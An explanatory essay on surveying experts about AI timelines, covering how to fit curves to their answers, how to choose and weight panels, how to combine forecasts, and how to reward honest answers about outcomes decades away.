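A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so in general it can match two of an expert's points exactly but not three. Adamczewski found that in the worst fits the curve went through two points and missed the third almost completely. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The cause was the measure of error, the squared difference between probabilities, under which a ten-point miss is equally bad everywhere, so turning 90% into 99.98% is no worse than turning 50% into 60%. Under the logarithmic measure that Adamczewski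 recommends, it is about 26 times worse. The larger penalty is right, because the respondent left a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait and the fitted curve left one in five thousand.

The last step is to check how much the result depends on the choice of distribution family. The median fixed-years answers for the probability of automating all occupations were 0%, 2% and 10% at 10, 20 and 50 years. The gamma, Weibull and lognormal distributions can all match these answers almost perfectly. Engineers use the Weibull for the lifetimes of machine parts, and in the lognormal the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

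| Family | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | Reaches 50% after | Reaches 90% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 142 years | 277 years |
| Gamma | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 158 years | 366 years |
| Lognormal | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | 229 years | 1,047 years |

This expert's answers give no reason to favour one row over another. Her 50% date could be in the 2160s or the 2250s, depending on which distribution family the analyst chose. An honest analyst would report her 10% date and leave out the 50% date.

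The choice of curve had surprisingly little effect on the overall results of the AI Impacts survey. Adamczewski tried the Weibull and other families, as well as flexible curves that pass through every point, and the combined curve barely moved. He thinks this may be because most of the individual fits were acceptable, but he doesn't fully understand it. One reason to trust the middle of the HLMI curve is that half of the respondents stated their 50% date outright. There is much less reason to trust the far end of the occupations curve. It reaches 80% in 2843 in Adamczewski's reproduction of the original method, but AI Impacts had asked half of the people behind it about no more than the next 50 years.

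Late dates are unreliable even when people state them directly. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the standard deviation of the answers was 59 years for the 10% date and 396 years for the 90% date.

Some experts think the event may never happen. A gamma curve can't represent someone who gives a 30% chance that machines will never do every job, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. Replacing "never" with 100 million years keeps these experts in the data, and Grace and colleagues found that the exact number made no difference, but the replacement still treats them as expecting the event eventually. It is cleaner to ask whether the event will happen by some distant date and then, assuming it does, when.

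### Anchors and narrow ranges

People estimating an unfamiliar quantity tend to start from any number they are shown and adjust too little. This is called anchoring, and surveys contain many numbers that can act as anchors.

Interval boundaries can act as anchors. When Eyting and Schmidt changed the position and width of the intervals in a separate experiment, the average and spread of people's stated beliefs changed considerably. In their main experiment, giving people more information improved point predictions more than it improved interval answers. They suspect that people who had anchored on the boundaries didn't make full use of what they had learned. If that also happens with AI forecasts, answers to a survey that asks about fixed years may change too little in response to real news.

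The baseline that experts are shown can also affect their forecasts. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI had assisted 2% of American working hours, and the median expert forecast 18% for 2030. The paper behind the baseline later gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues adopted the midpoint, 4.1%. They describe 18% as roughly four times the current level, which is correct for the new baseline, but the experts had seen the old one and were forecasting a ninefold rise. Nobody knows what they would have said if they had seen 4.1%. Experts who think in multiples would have said 37% (9 × 4.1%), and those who think in percentage points about 20% (4.1% + 16 points). A baseline is still worth showing, because without one many people would be guessing at the present as well as the future. The organiser can show the whole range, or withhold the baseline from a random part of the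 panel and compare the answers.

An expert's own first answer can also be an anchor. When people give a best guess and then a range around it, they usually make the range too narrow, and ranges they are 90% sure of contain the truth much less than 90% of the time. Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 in time to correct its range, so the correction has to happen during the interview.

One common remedy for anchoring is to start with the extremes. The interviewer asks for the earliest year in which AGI could plausibly arrive and has the expert describe how it would happen, then does the same for the latest. The interviewer then finds the median, which is the year at which the expert would be equally willing to bet on AGI arriving before or after it. The 10% date is the year at which the expert would be equally willing to bet on AGI arriving by then or on drawing the one red ball from a bag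 of ten. Starting with the extremes doesn't eliminate anchoring, because they are anchors too, but having one on each side widens the expert's range.

After that, the interviewer should show the expert the curve that her answers imply. AI Impacts respondents never saw theirs. The expert with the 5, 20 and 50-year answers would learn that they implied a 24% chance of HLMI within 10 years and an 81% chance within 40. People in the fixed-years group, who had to state those chances themselves, typically said 10% and 50%. She might well decide that 81% is too high and revise her dates, or she might keep them knowing what they imply. Doing this with even a few hundred respondents would also give the best available evidence on which format people endorse when they can see the results of both.

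### Converting LEAP's AGI dates

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts whether the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 and, separately, when. The median date of 2050 therefore assumes that the panel does recognise it before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chances are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The overall 50% date is the year when the conditional curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. A straight line puts that at about 2057 and a gamma curve gives almost the same year, so the result hardly depends on the method. The same caution applies to the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Their overall probability by 2047 is therefore 40%, so their overall 50% date must be later.

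The early end of the curve is much less certain. LEAP didn't ask for any date below the 25% mark, so the chance of AGI by 2030 depends entirely on the choice of curve. A straight line from 2026 to 2039 gives 6%, a gamma curve 3% and a lognormal 1%. (The gamma curve also puts about 4% of its probability after 2100, which the question rules out, so the analyst has to cut it off there and rescale.) A government that needs the probability of AGI by 2030 would do better to ask experts for it directly. The hazard rate, the chance per year given that the event hasn't happened yet, is uncertain in the early years for the same reason.

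Conditional dates can also mislead when someone compares two surveys. Suppose an expert's answers match LEAP's medians, and a year later she raises her chance of AGI before 2100 from 80% to 95%, putting all of the extra 15 points after 2065. Her chances of AGI by 2039, 2050 and 2065 haven't changed. But her conditional median is the date when her overall probability reaches half of its 2100 value, which is now 47.5% instead of 40%, so it moves from 2050 to about 2056. She would appear to have pushed AGI back by six years, even though she has become more confident that it will arrive before 2100. Converting to overall probabilities before comparing the surveys avoids this error.

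All of this treats the median expert as a person with one set of beliefs, and there may be no such person. The 80% and the three dates are medians of four separate sets of answers, and a different expert may be in the middle each time. With three invented experts, it is easy to see what can go wrong:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if it happens | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 100% | 90% | 90% |
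| David | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Emma | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 15% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' beliefs is 15%, and none of the three believes anything close to 40%. The shortcut gives the correct median if ranking the experts by how likely they think AGI is produces the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it, because the same person is then in the middle of every column. Real experts probably lean that way, so LEAP's 40% may not be far off, but checking it requires their individual answers.

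The organiser should multiply those answers for each expert before combining the results across the panel. Some experts will turn out to give AGI less than a 50% chance before 2100, so they have no 50% date this century. The organiser should count these experts as "after 2100" when taking the median date, because leaving them out would make the panel look more confident of early AGI than it is.

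## Choosing the panel and combining its answers

A panel's forecast depends on whom the organiser invites, who replies and how the organiser combines their answers. In a spring 2026 survey, LEAP asked three groups when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median dates of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public, so the choice of group could move the forecast by up to nine years.

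### What each group knows and who is missing

AI researchers are the traditional choice because they know which technical problems have been hard to solve and why. Surveyors usually find them through publications and citations, which favours people whose methods have already succeeded and misses those whose employers keep their work secret. Researchers' knowledge can also be narrow. An expert in computer vision may know no more than an economist about how soon AI could do legal work.

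Staff at the leading AI companies, like their executives, know about unreleased models and often have money at stake. They are also hard to recruit. Murphy and colleagues mention that several LEAP panelists skip some questions because they have inside information, which means the panel loses answers from people who may know the most about those questions.

Economists know how slowly companies adopted earlier technologies, which helps with questions about jobs and growth. Many of those who study AI presumably chose the subject because they expected it to matter, so LEAP also invites members of a general panel of American economists. Policy specialists follow regulation and AI companies' commitments. Some work for organisations founded out of worry about advanced AI, and people who expect little from AI probably seldom apply for those jobs.

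Superforecasters earned their record of accuracy on subjects other than AI. Most of those on LEAP came from the top 2% in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question, opened in September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of that year. Answering such questions well requires care with probabilities, but not knowledge of machine learning or the ability to forecast decades ahead. LEAP's superforecasters do seem to work hard, with a median time of 90 minutes per survey, compared with 44 for the experts and 29 for the public.

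Members of the public know how people like themselves use AI, which matters for questions about adoption. But LEAP's public sample is mostly people who had already taken part in demanding online studies for the same institute. They are probably more patient and more comfortable with computers than the average American.

### One large sample or several small ones

For its 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied (about 10%), and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The selection rule is simple enough to repeat every year, but it probably under-represents the frontier laboratories.

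LEAP has four sampling frames, which are lists of people a survey could invite. For computer scientists, the institute used citation counts and top-rated conference papers. For economists, it added speakers at AI conferences, and for policy specialists it used the staff pages of think tanks. It found industry staff through the published contributor lists of leading models and companies that had raised at least $500 million.

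| Type of expert | People in the frame | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Together that is 280 people, or 7% of the frames. AI Impacts achieved a higher rate, but LEAP asks its panelists to complete a survey every month. Most of the other 59 experts on the panel presumably came through referrals. Invitees could recommend colleagues, and the form asked for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, to avoid a panel of like-minded friends. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters, out of 67 invited, and about 1,400 members of the public.

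AI Impacts has a larger sample of experts than LEAP, but this advantage is small. If half of a random sample expected some milestone by 2040, the standard error of that share would be 1.3 percentage points with AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents and 2.7 points with LEAP's 339.

Nonresponse can cause a much larger error. If 10% of the people invited reply, and half of those expect the milestone by 2040, the share among all invitees could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the others expect it by then, to 95%, if all of them do. Both extremes are very unlikely, but a larger sample with the same response rate would leave the range just as wide.

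The evidence on whether respondents represent everyone invited is mixed. In 2023, most of the groups that AI Impacts compared responded at similar rates. But in the 2016 round, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than nonrespondents. Murphy and colleagues note that both traits were associated with more optimistic views of when human-level AI would arrive, so that round's dates were probably somewhat earlier than the full invited group would have given.

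### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting makes some respondents count more than others so that the sample resembles the group the organiser wanted to survey. LEAP's first survey had two large mismatches, one of which concerned Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to improve the world and includes many people worried about AI.

| | Invited | Responded | After reweighting |
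|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI laboratory | 18% | 8% | 16% |

To correct the first row alone, the organiser would give people with ties to Effective Altruism a weight of 0.14 / 0.28 = 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 0.86 / 0.72 = 1.19. Correcting the second row would then move the first away from its target. LEAP therefore uses raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another and repeats the cycle until all of them are close to their targets. LEAP also sets targets for experience, age, gender, continent, education and type of expert.

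Murphy and colleagues found that reweighting didn't substantially change any of their results, probably because it moves the average only slightly even when the groups disagree. Suppose people with ties to Effective Altruism, who count for 28% of the average without weights and 14% with them, gave a milestone a 60% chance on average and everyone else gave it 40%. The overall average would be 0.28 × 60 + 0.72 × 40 = 45.6% without weights and 0.14 × 60 + 0.86 × 40 = 42.8% with them, a difference of 2.8 points.

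The small effect of reweighting doesn't rule out bias from non-response. Weighting corrects the proportions of the groups, but it works only if the people who replied in each group resemble those who didn't. The laboratory staff who replied get a weight of about 0.18 / 0.08 = 2.25. If the people building the most advanced models declined because their work is confidential, LEAP is giving more than double weight to colleagues who haven't seen those models and may answer differently.

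An organiser could test this by choosing a few hundred non-respondents at random and offering them much more money to answer a single question. Müller and Bostrom's attempt got three answers from 28 people, so the offer would have to be generous.

Weights can't represent people outside the sampling frames, and they depend on a chosen target. For the public, LEAP uses the American census. No census of AI experts exists, so LEAP gives each of its four types of expert a quarter of the total weight, although policy specialists made up 34% of the respondents. Equal weighting is a reasonable decision about whose opinions should count, but a different decision would be just as consistent with the data.

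Weighting also reduces precision. A weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted one of size (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. Correcting for laboratory staff alone would make 339 experts about as informative as 298. This loss is small, but it grows quickly when a few people have to represent many.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of a milestone happening by 2035 at 2%, 10% and 40%. The median is 10%, and the mean is (2 + 10 + 40) / 3, or about 17%.

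A third rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability, so the experts' odds are 0.0204, 0.111 and 0.667. Their product is 0.00151, and the cube root of that is 0.115. Converting back to a probability gives 0.115 / 1.115, or about 10%. This matches the median only by coincidence. If the first expert had said 0.02% instead of 2%, the median would still be 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would give about 2.4%.

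| Rule | 2%, 10%, 40% | 0.02%, 10%, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.3% | 2.4% |

The median is the safest choice for a large survey, where some people will misread the question or type an extra zero. Murphy and colleagues use it for most of LEAP's results and report that it performs well in many settings. But it can hide deep disagreement. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

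Medians also don't have to sum to 100%, even when each expert's probabilities do. If three experts divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 10/70/20 and 20/10/70, the median for each scenario is 20%, and the three medians total 60%. This is why LEAP reports means when its options have to sum to 100%.

The mean also suits someone who must act and has no reason to trust one expert over another. A government deciding how much to spend preparing for a rare disaster should take a single answer of 40% seriously, and the median ignores how high that answer is. But one careless answer can determine the mean. If 99 people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the mean is about 0.6%, six times what nearly everyone believes.

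The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which is right if the panelists have thought carefully about small probabilities. It suits a small group of practised forecasters. In a general survey, a single answer of 0% would make the combined forecast zero, whatever everyone else said.

None of these rules account for whether the experts are relying on the same evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50% for a milestone, and each moves to 80% after making a separate discovery. Each discovery multiplied the odds by four, so someone who knew both would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If the two experts had instead read the same article, the right answer would be 80%. The median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds all give 80% in both cases.

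*Partial Information Framework* (2015) proposes combining forecasts in two steps, first removing any bias and then merging the unbiased forecasts with a model of how their information overlaps. This is sensible for questions with a long record of outcomes, but nobody can measure the bias in AGI forecasts, so the first step would be guesswork.

When each expert provides a whole curve, the organiser can pool the curves by averaging the experts' probabilities at every date. If one expert gives a 50% chance of a milestone by 2032 and another gives 2%, the pooled chance is 26%. The pooled distribution shows the full range of futures the panel considers possible, including those only a minority expects, but it is less suitable as a best forecast. Murphy and colleagues point out that pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a poorly calibrated one, usually because it is too cautious, as in the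 example of the two discoveries.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A pooled distribution can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, separates these two causes:

> total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their mean dates

Suppose two experts give median dates of 2032 and 2048, each with a standard deviation of eight years. Each expert's variance is 8² = 64, so the average variance is also 64. The formula uses mean dates, which tend to be later than medians for waiting times. If the mean is later than the median by the same number of years for both experts, their means are still 16 years apart. Each mean is then eight years from the midpoint, so the variance between the experts is also 64. The total variance is 128, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their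 disagreement, and the pooled standard deviation is √128, or about 11.3 years.

LEAP's overall split, 49% uncertainty and 51% disagreement, is close to this example, but the split varies with the forecast horizon. For the share of American working hours that generative AI assists, uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 53% in forecasts for 2030. The pooled standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 for 2030. Both uncertainty and disagreement were therefore greater for the later date, but disagreement grew by a larger factor.

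The split relies on people describing their own uncertainty correctly, and they usually give ranges that are too narrow. If the two experts should have had standard deviations of 12 years, the average variance would be 144, and disagreement would account for only 64 / 208, or 31%, of the total. LEAP's 51% is therefore probably too high. The figure also depends on the curve the analyst fits to each expert's three quantiles, particularly at the extremes.

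Recruiting more experts of the same kind makes the estimate of the pooled curve more precise but doesn't narrow the curve. Discussion might reduce disagreement by spreading evidence that only some panelists have, though it can also lead them to agree without evidence.

### Bias, information and noise

The variance split describes how forecasts differ from one another, but not how they differ from the truth. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) addresses the latter with a model that divides forecasting performance into three parts.

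They explain information, bias and noise with two tosses of a fair coin, where forecasters predict the chance of two heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should say 25%. One who sees the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation is information because it is correlated with the outcome. One who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% before any toss, which is bias. One who watches an unrelated coin by mistake will also switch between 50% and 0%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

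For real events, Satopää and colleagues assume that all the evidence for and against an event adds up to a hidden number Z*, with a variance of 1, and that the event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression of it, Z, and turns that impression into a probability. The three parts are then:

- Bias: the average of Z minus the average of Z*.
- Information: the covariance of Z and Z*, which measures how far they move together, from 0 for none to 1 for complete knowledge.
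- Noise: the variance of Z that remains after subtracting that covariance.

One event isn't enough to separate bias, noise and missing information. If a forecaster says 70% and the event doesn't happen, any of the three could be the cause. Over many events, forecasts that are too high on average point to bias, while scatter unrelated to the outcomes points to noise. Satopää and colleagues fit the model to two groups of forecasters at once. To calculate how much each part contributes to the difference in Brier score, they change bias, information and noise one at a time from the first group's values to the second's. The order of the changes affects the answer, so they average over all six orders.

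They applied this to the tournament that produced the superforecasters, using forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The organisers had randomly assigned people to receive probability training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The superforecasters were selected for their performance, so the comparison with them wasn't randomised. The table shows how much each part reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the first group's expected score.

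| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecaster teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The first row is surprising because the organisers designed the training to reduce biases, such as neglecting how often similar events happen, yet almost all of the benefit came from less noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training taught people to turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. Teamwork improved all three parts and was the only intervention that clearly reduced bias. The teams had received warnings about groupthink, so an ordinary committee might not do as well.

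Noise may not always be the main problem. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the same model to language models trained to forecast under different scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score gained more from information than the other versions did, and it gained little from reduced noise.

A panel on long-range AI may also have a different balance of bias and noise. The tournament forecasts in this analysis were made at most 60 days before resolution, and teamwork affected bias more at the longer end of that range. People who forecast AGI have never had feedback on a similar question, so they can't have learned whether they are consistently too early or too late. Nobody can fit the model to their forecasts to find out, because it needs resolved questions, and the comparison of trained and untrained individuals used 191 of them. The model also has only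 one bias for each group, so a group in which half always guessed too high and half too low would look noisy rather than biased.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of combining forecasts and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

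Averaging forecasts tends to cancel independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose each panelist's date for a milestone is wrong by a shared error of b years plus an independent error with a standard deviation of s years. The average of n panelists' dates then has a typical error of √(b² + s²/n) years. If b is 6 and s is 10, the typical error is 11.7 years for one person, 6.3 for a panel of 25 and 6.0 for a panel of 400. Adding more panelists can't reduce it below 6 years, because the shared error remains.

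A shared error can come from the survey itself, as with the outdated baseline for working hours that LEAP showed all its experts. It can also come from experts reading the same news or learning from the same teachers, which is the best argument for recruiting several kinds of expert. If the experts in each of four groups shared an error of about six years, and the errors were independent between groups, the average of the four groups would have an error of about 6 / √4, or three years.

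Whether LEAP gets this benefit is unclear. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The groups may agree because the evidence supports similar forecasts, or because they all follow the same benchmarks and commentators. We can't tell which from their forecasts alone.

LEAP's panelists can also compare their answers with everyone else's once the institute publishes the results, so their errors may become less independent over time. An organiser who wants the benefits of discussion should first collect everyone's answers privately, then let the panelists talk and answer again. Errors in the first set are more independent, so they cancel better when averaged, and comparing the two sets shows how far people moved toward one another.

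## Rewarding honest answers when the outcome is decades away

Collecting answers privately stops panelists from copying one another but gives them no reason to think hard or say what they believe. On questions that resolve soon, organisers can give them one by paying them according to a proper scoring rule. Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050, so organisers have looked for something else to base payment on.

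### What a payment in 2050 is worth today

Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) for a forecast of whether AGI will exist by the end of 2050. One expert would say 50% without doing any research, but some research would convince her that the chance is 70%. If 70% is right, her expected Brier score is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 50%, so the research raises her expected payment by $40. If she discounts future money at 5% a year, $40 in 24 years is worth $12.40 today. If she also sees only an even chance that the organiser will still be around to pay, it is worth $6.20.

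She still does best by reporting what she believes. As Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a proper scoring rule stays proper when the organiser multiplies it by a constant, such as the chance of ever paying. But other motives can easily outweigh $6.20. People with little or nothing to gain from accuracy may report a preference, such as the date they hope for. A policy specialist whose employer campaigns on AI risk may give an early date to show allegiance, and a well-known sceptic may give a late one for the same reason. Others will settle for a round number like 50%, because nobody rewards them for working out whether 43% would be better.

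Late payment can also bias answers. In Lehmann's example, a firm promises to pay someone later for forecasting whether it will go bankrupt. She can collect only if the firm survives, so she does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy. AGI forecasts have a milder version of this problem. Suppose an expert believes AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, but thinks a dollar would be worth only a quarter as much to her if it did, because she would be either very rich or dead. Her best answer is (0.4 × 0.25) / (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 1), or about 14%.

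The timing of payment can have the opposite effect. A question about AGI by 2050 can resolve "yes" in any year but "no" only at the end. If the organiser pays on resolution and a "yes" would come around 2035, a "yes" payment is worth about twice as much today as a "no" payment, at a 5% annual discount rate. Ignoring the first problem, an expert who believes 40% now does best by reporting 58%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a similar flaw in scores that weight people by the share of a question's life they took part in. If a 100-day question resolves after ten days, people who forecast from the start get full weight instead of a tenth, which encourages high early probabilities for events that could happen at any time. Paying everyone on the same date regardless of the outcome fixes the timing problem but makes early payment impossible.

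### Paying for the answers that resolve soon

LEAP pays experts about $167 and superforecasters about $83 for each survey they complete, whatever they answer. It also offers prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. Several of its questions ask about more than one date, such as the share of American electricity that AI will use in 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute can score the 2027 answers and award prizes long before 2040.

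Rewarding accurate forecasts for 2027 as a way to get honest ones for 2040 assumes that forecasters will bring the same effort and honesty to both. This is plausible for electricity forecasts, because anyone who has worked out how many data centres companies can build by 2027 has already done some of the work for 2040. But a forecaster could still answer carefully for 2027 and give a politically motivated answer for 2040.

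Paying for only some answers works best when respondents can't tell which ones will count. If a researcher plans to repeat one of ten published studies but hasn't said which, people predicting the results have a reason to do their best on all ten. But with AI forecasts, respondents can tell from the dates which answers won't be scored for years.

The organiser can reduce this problem by choosing near-term questions that depend on the same beliefs as the distant one. A panelist who exaggerates how soon AGI will arrive must either exaggerate next year's benchmark scores too and lose prize money, or give near-term answers that are visibly inconsistent with the AGI date.

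Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. Suppose two panelists both give an event a 70% chance, and a single prize goes to whoever scores better on it. If one reports 70% and the other reports 100%, the one who exaggerates wins if the event happens, which both think is 70% likely. One solution is a lottery in which each point of score adds the same amount to a person's chance of winning. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, design contests in which honesty is the best strategy and describe them as easy to implement.

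### Predicting the other group's median

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser pay for distant forecasts immediately. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong forecasting records, dividing them into two groups that can't communicate, and asking each person to predict the other group's median. The smaller the squared distance between prediction and median, the larger the prize. Someone who expects the other group to be accurate should predict a median close to her own best estimate of the truth.

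Forecasters rewarded for agreeing can also agree without doing any research. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if all three give the same number. They could do the research and all say 500 million, but they would earn just as much by all saying zero. Karger and colleagues argue that agreeing on zero fails if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the research, since the others can match her answer only by doing it too. Their argument also assumes that everyone who does the research reaches the same answer, which is unlikely when the question is about AGI.

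In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on ten questions that would resolve within four weeks, such as the price of oil and the number of COVID-19 cases in India on June 30. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes. In the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a separate panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random and told participants that nobody would score their answers.

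The table gives each group's median error on a scale where the control group's mean is zero and lower is better. (The control group's own median is below zero because some very inaccurate forecasters raise its mean.)

| Group | People | Error of 50% quantiles | Error of all five quantiles | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
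| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The group scored against outcomes and the reciprocal group were equally accurate on the 50% quantiles, and both beat the control group. Across all five quantiles, the group scored against outcomes had slightly less error than the reciprocal group. But the researchers measured error by adding up the squared distance of each quantile from the outcome, which favors narrow ranges whether or not they are justified. The group scored against outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions, so its advantage may not reflect better forecasting.

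These are good results for reciprocal scoring, but the conditions favoured it. The researchers told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are very accurate and that the best way to match them was to be accurate, so participants had little reason to report anything but their beliefs. Lehmann points out that predicting a separate elite panel differs from the original idea of two groups predicting each other. The researchers also told the control group to answer as if they were "talking with friends", which may account for some of its larger error.

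The second study did use two groups, and most of its questions could never resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They then repeated the estimate for each of 13 policy changes, such as a federal mask mandate, assuming the government introduced it immediately. The two teams ranked the policies for 2020 in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Together they expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to have the largest effect, saving more than 40,000 lives in 2020.

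Agreement between the teams doesn't show that they were right. Only the forecasts that assumed no policy change could be checked. For 2021, the median forecaster expected about 110,000 deaths and gave a 95% chance of fewer than 300,000. By the end of September, deaths had already reached 317,000.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist, published a different solution in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the panel will choose each answer. A person who chose answer k receives

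> score = ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

where x_k is the share of the panel that chose k, ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y_j is this person's own prediction for answer j. The number α, which is above zero, sets the weight of the second part.

The first part, the information score, rewards answers that are more common than the panel predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel answers "yes" when asked whether AGI will arrive by 2040, and the panel had predicted 20%. Each person who said "yes" scores ln(0.30 / 0.20), or about 0.41. If the panel had predicted 80% for "no", each person who said "no" scores ln(0.70 / 0.80), or about −0.13. The second part rewards accurate predictions of the shares and has a maximum of zero. Before multiplying by α, someone who predicted 25% "yes" loses less than 0.01, and someone who predicted 10% loses about 0.15.

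This encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose the experts all consider two situations equally likely. In one, the evidence has persuaded 40% of them that AGI will arrive by 2040, and in the other it has persuaded 10%. A persuaded expert should consider the first situation four times as likely as the second, so she expects 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34% to say "yes". By the same reasoning, an unpersuaded expert expects 22%. The persuaded expert therefore thinks most of her colleagues underestimate how common her view is. If everyone else is honest, her expected information score is about 0.17 for saying "yes" and −0.12 for saying "no".

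Unlike reciprocal scoring, this can reward a minority for disagreeing. But it depends on the experts starting with the same assumptions about how opinions might be distributed, as in the example, and expecting each other to be honest. It also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so a panel that sincerely shares a mistaken view would score no worse than one that was right.

The biggest practical difficulty with methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify is explaining them to respondents. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these methods and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. He mostly blames their complexity, since an incentive can't affect people who don't understand it. An organiser can simply tell respondents that honest answers earn the most, and Karger and colleagues report that a 2017 study found Prelec's method made people more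 honest in online surveys. However, such a study can't easily separate the effect of the formula from the effect of being told to be honest.

### A skilled group in place of the outcome

In proxy scoring, people give their own forecast of the event, which is then scored with an ordinary scoring rule using a substitute, or proxy, for the outcome. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) suggest a version of the Brier score, (p − q)², where p is the person's forecast and q is the proxy, such as the combined forecast of a skilled group.

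For q, they recommend extremizing the group's mean forecast, which means moving it further from 50%. One common formula, m² / (m² + (1 − m)²), where m is the mean, turns 80% into 94%. As with the two experts in the previous section, this adjustment is right if the forecasters made separate discoveries, but it makes the forecast far too confident if they read the same article.

A good proxy can reveal skill faster than real outcomes. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% and another 50%. Under the ordinary Brier score, the worse forecaster wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. If both are instead scored against a skilled group's forecast of 65%, the better forecaster always wins, with a score of 0.0025 against 0.0225 (lower is better). Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scoring on data from a large geopolitical tournament and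 found it competitive with proper scoring when there were few questions. But a biased proxy can reward the wrong forecaster. If the skilled group had said 55%, the two scores would have been swapped.

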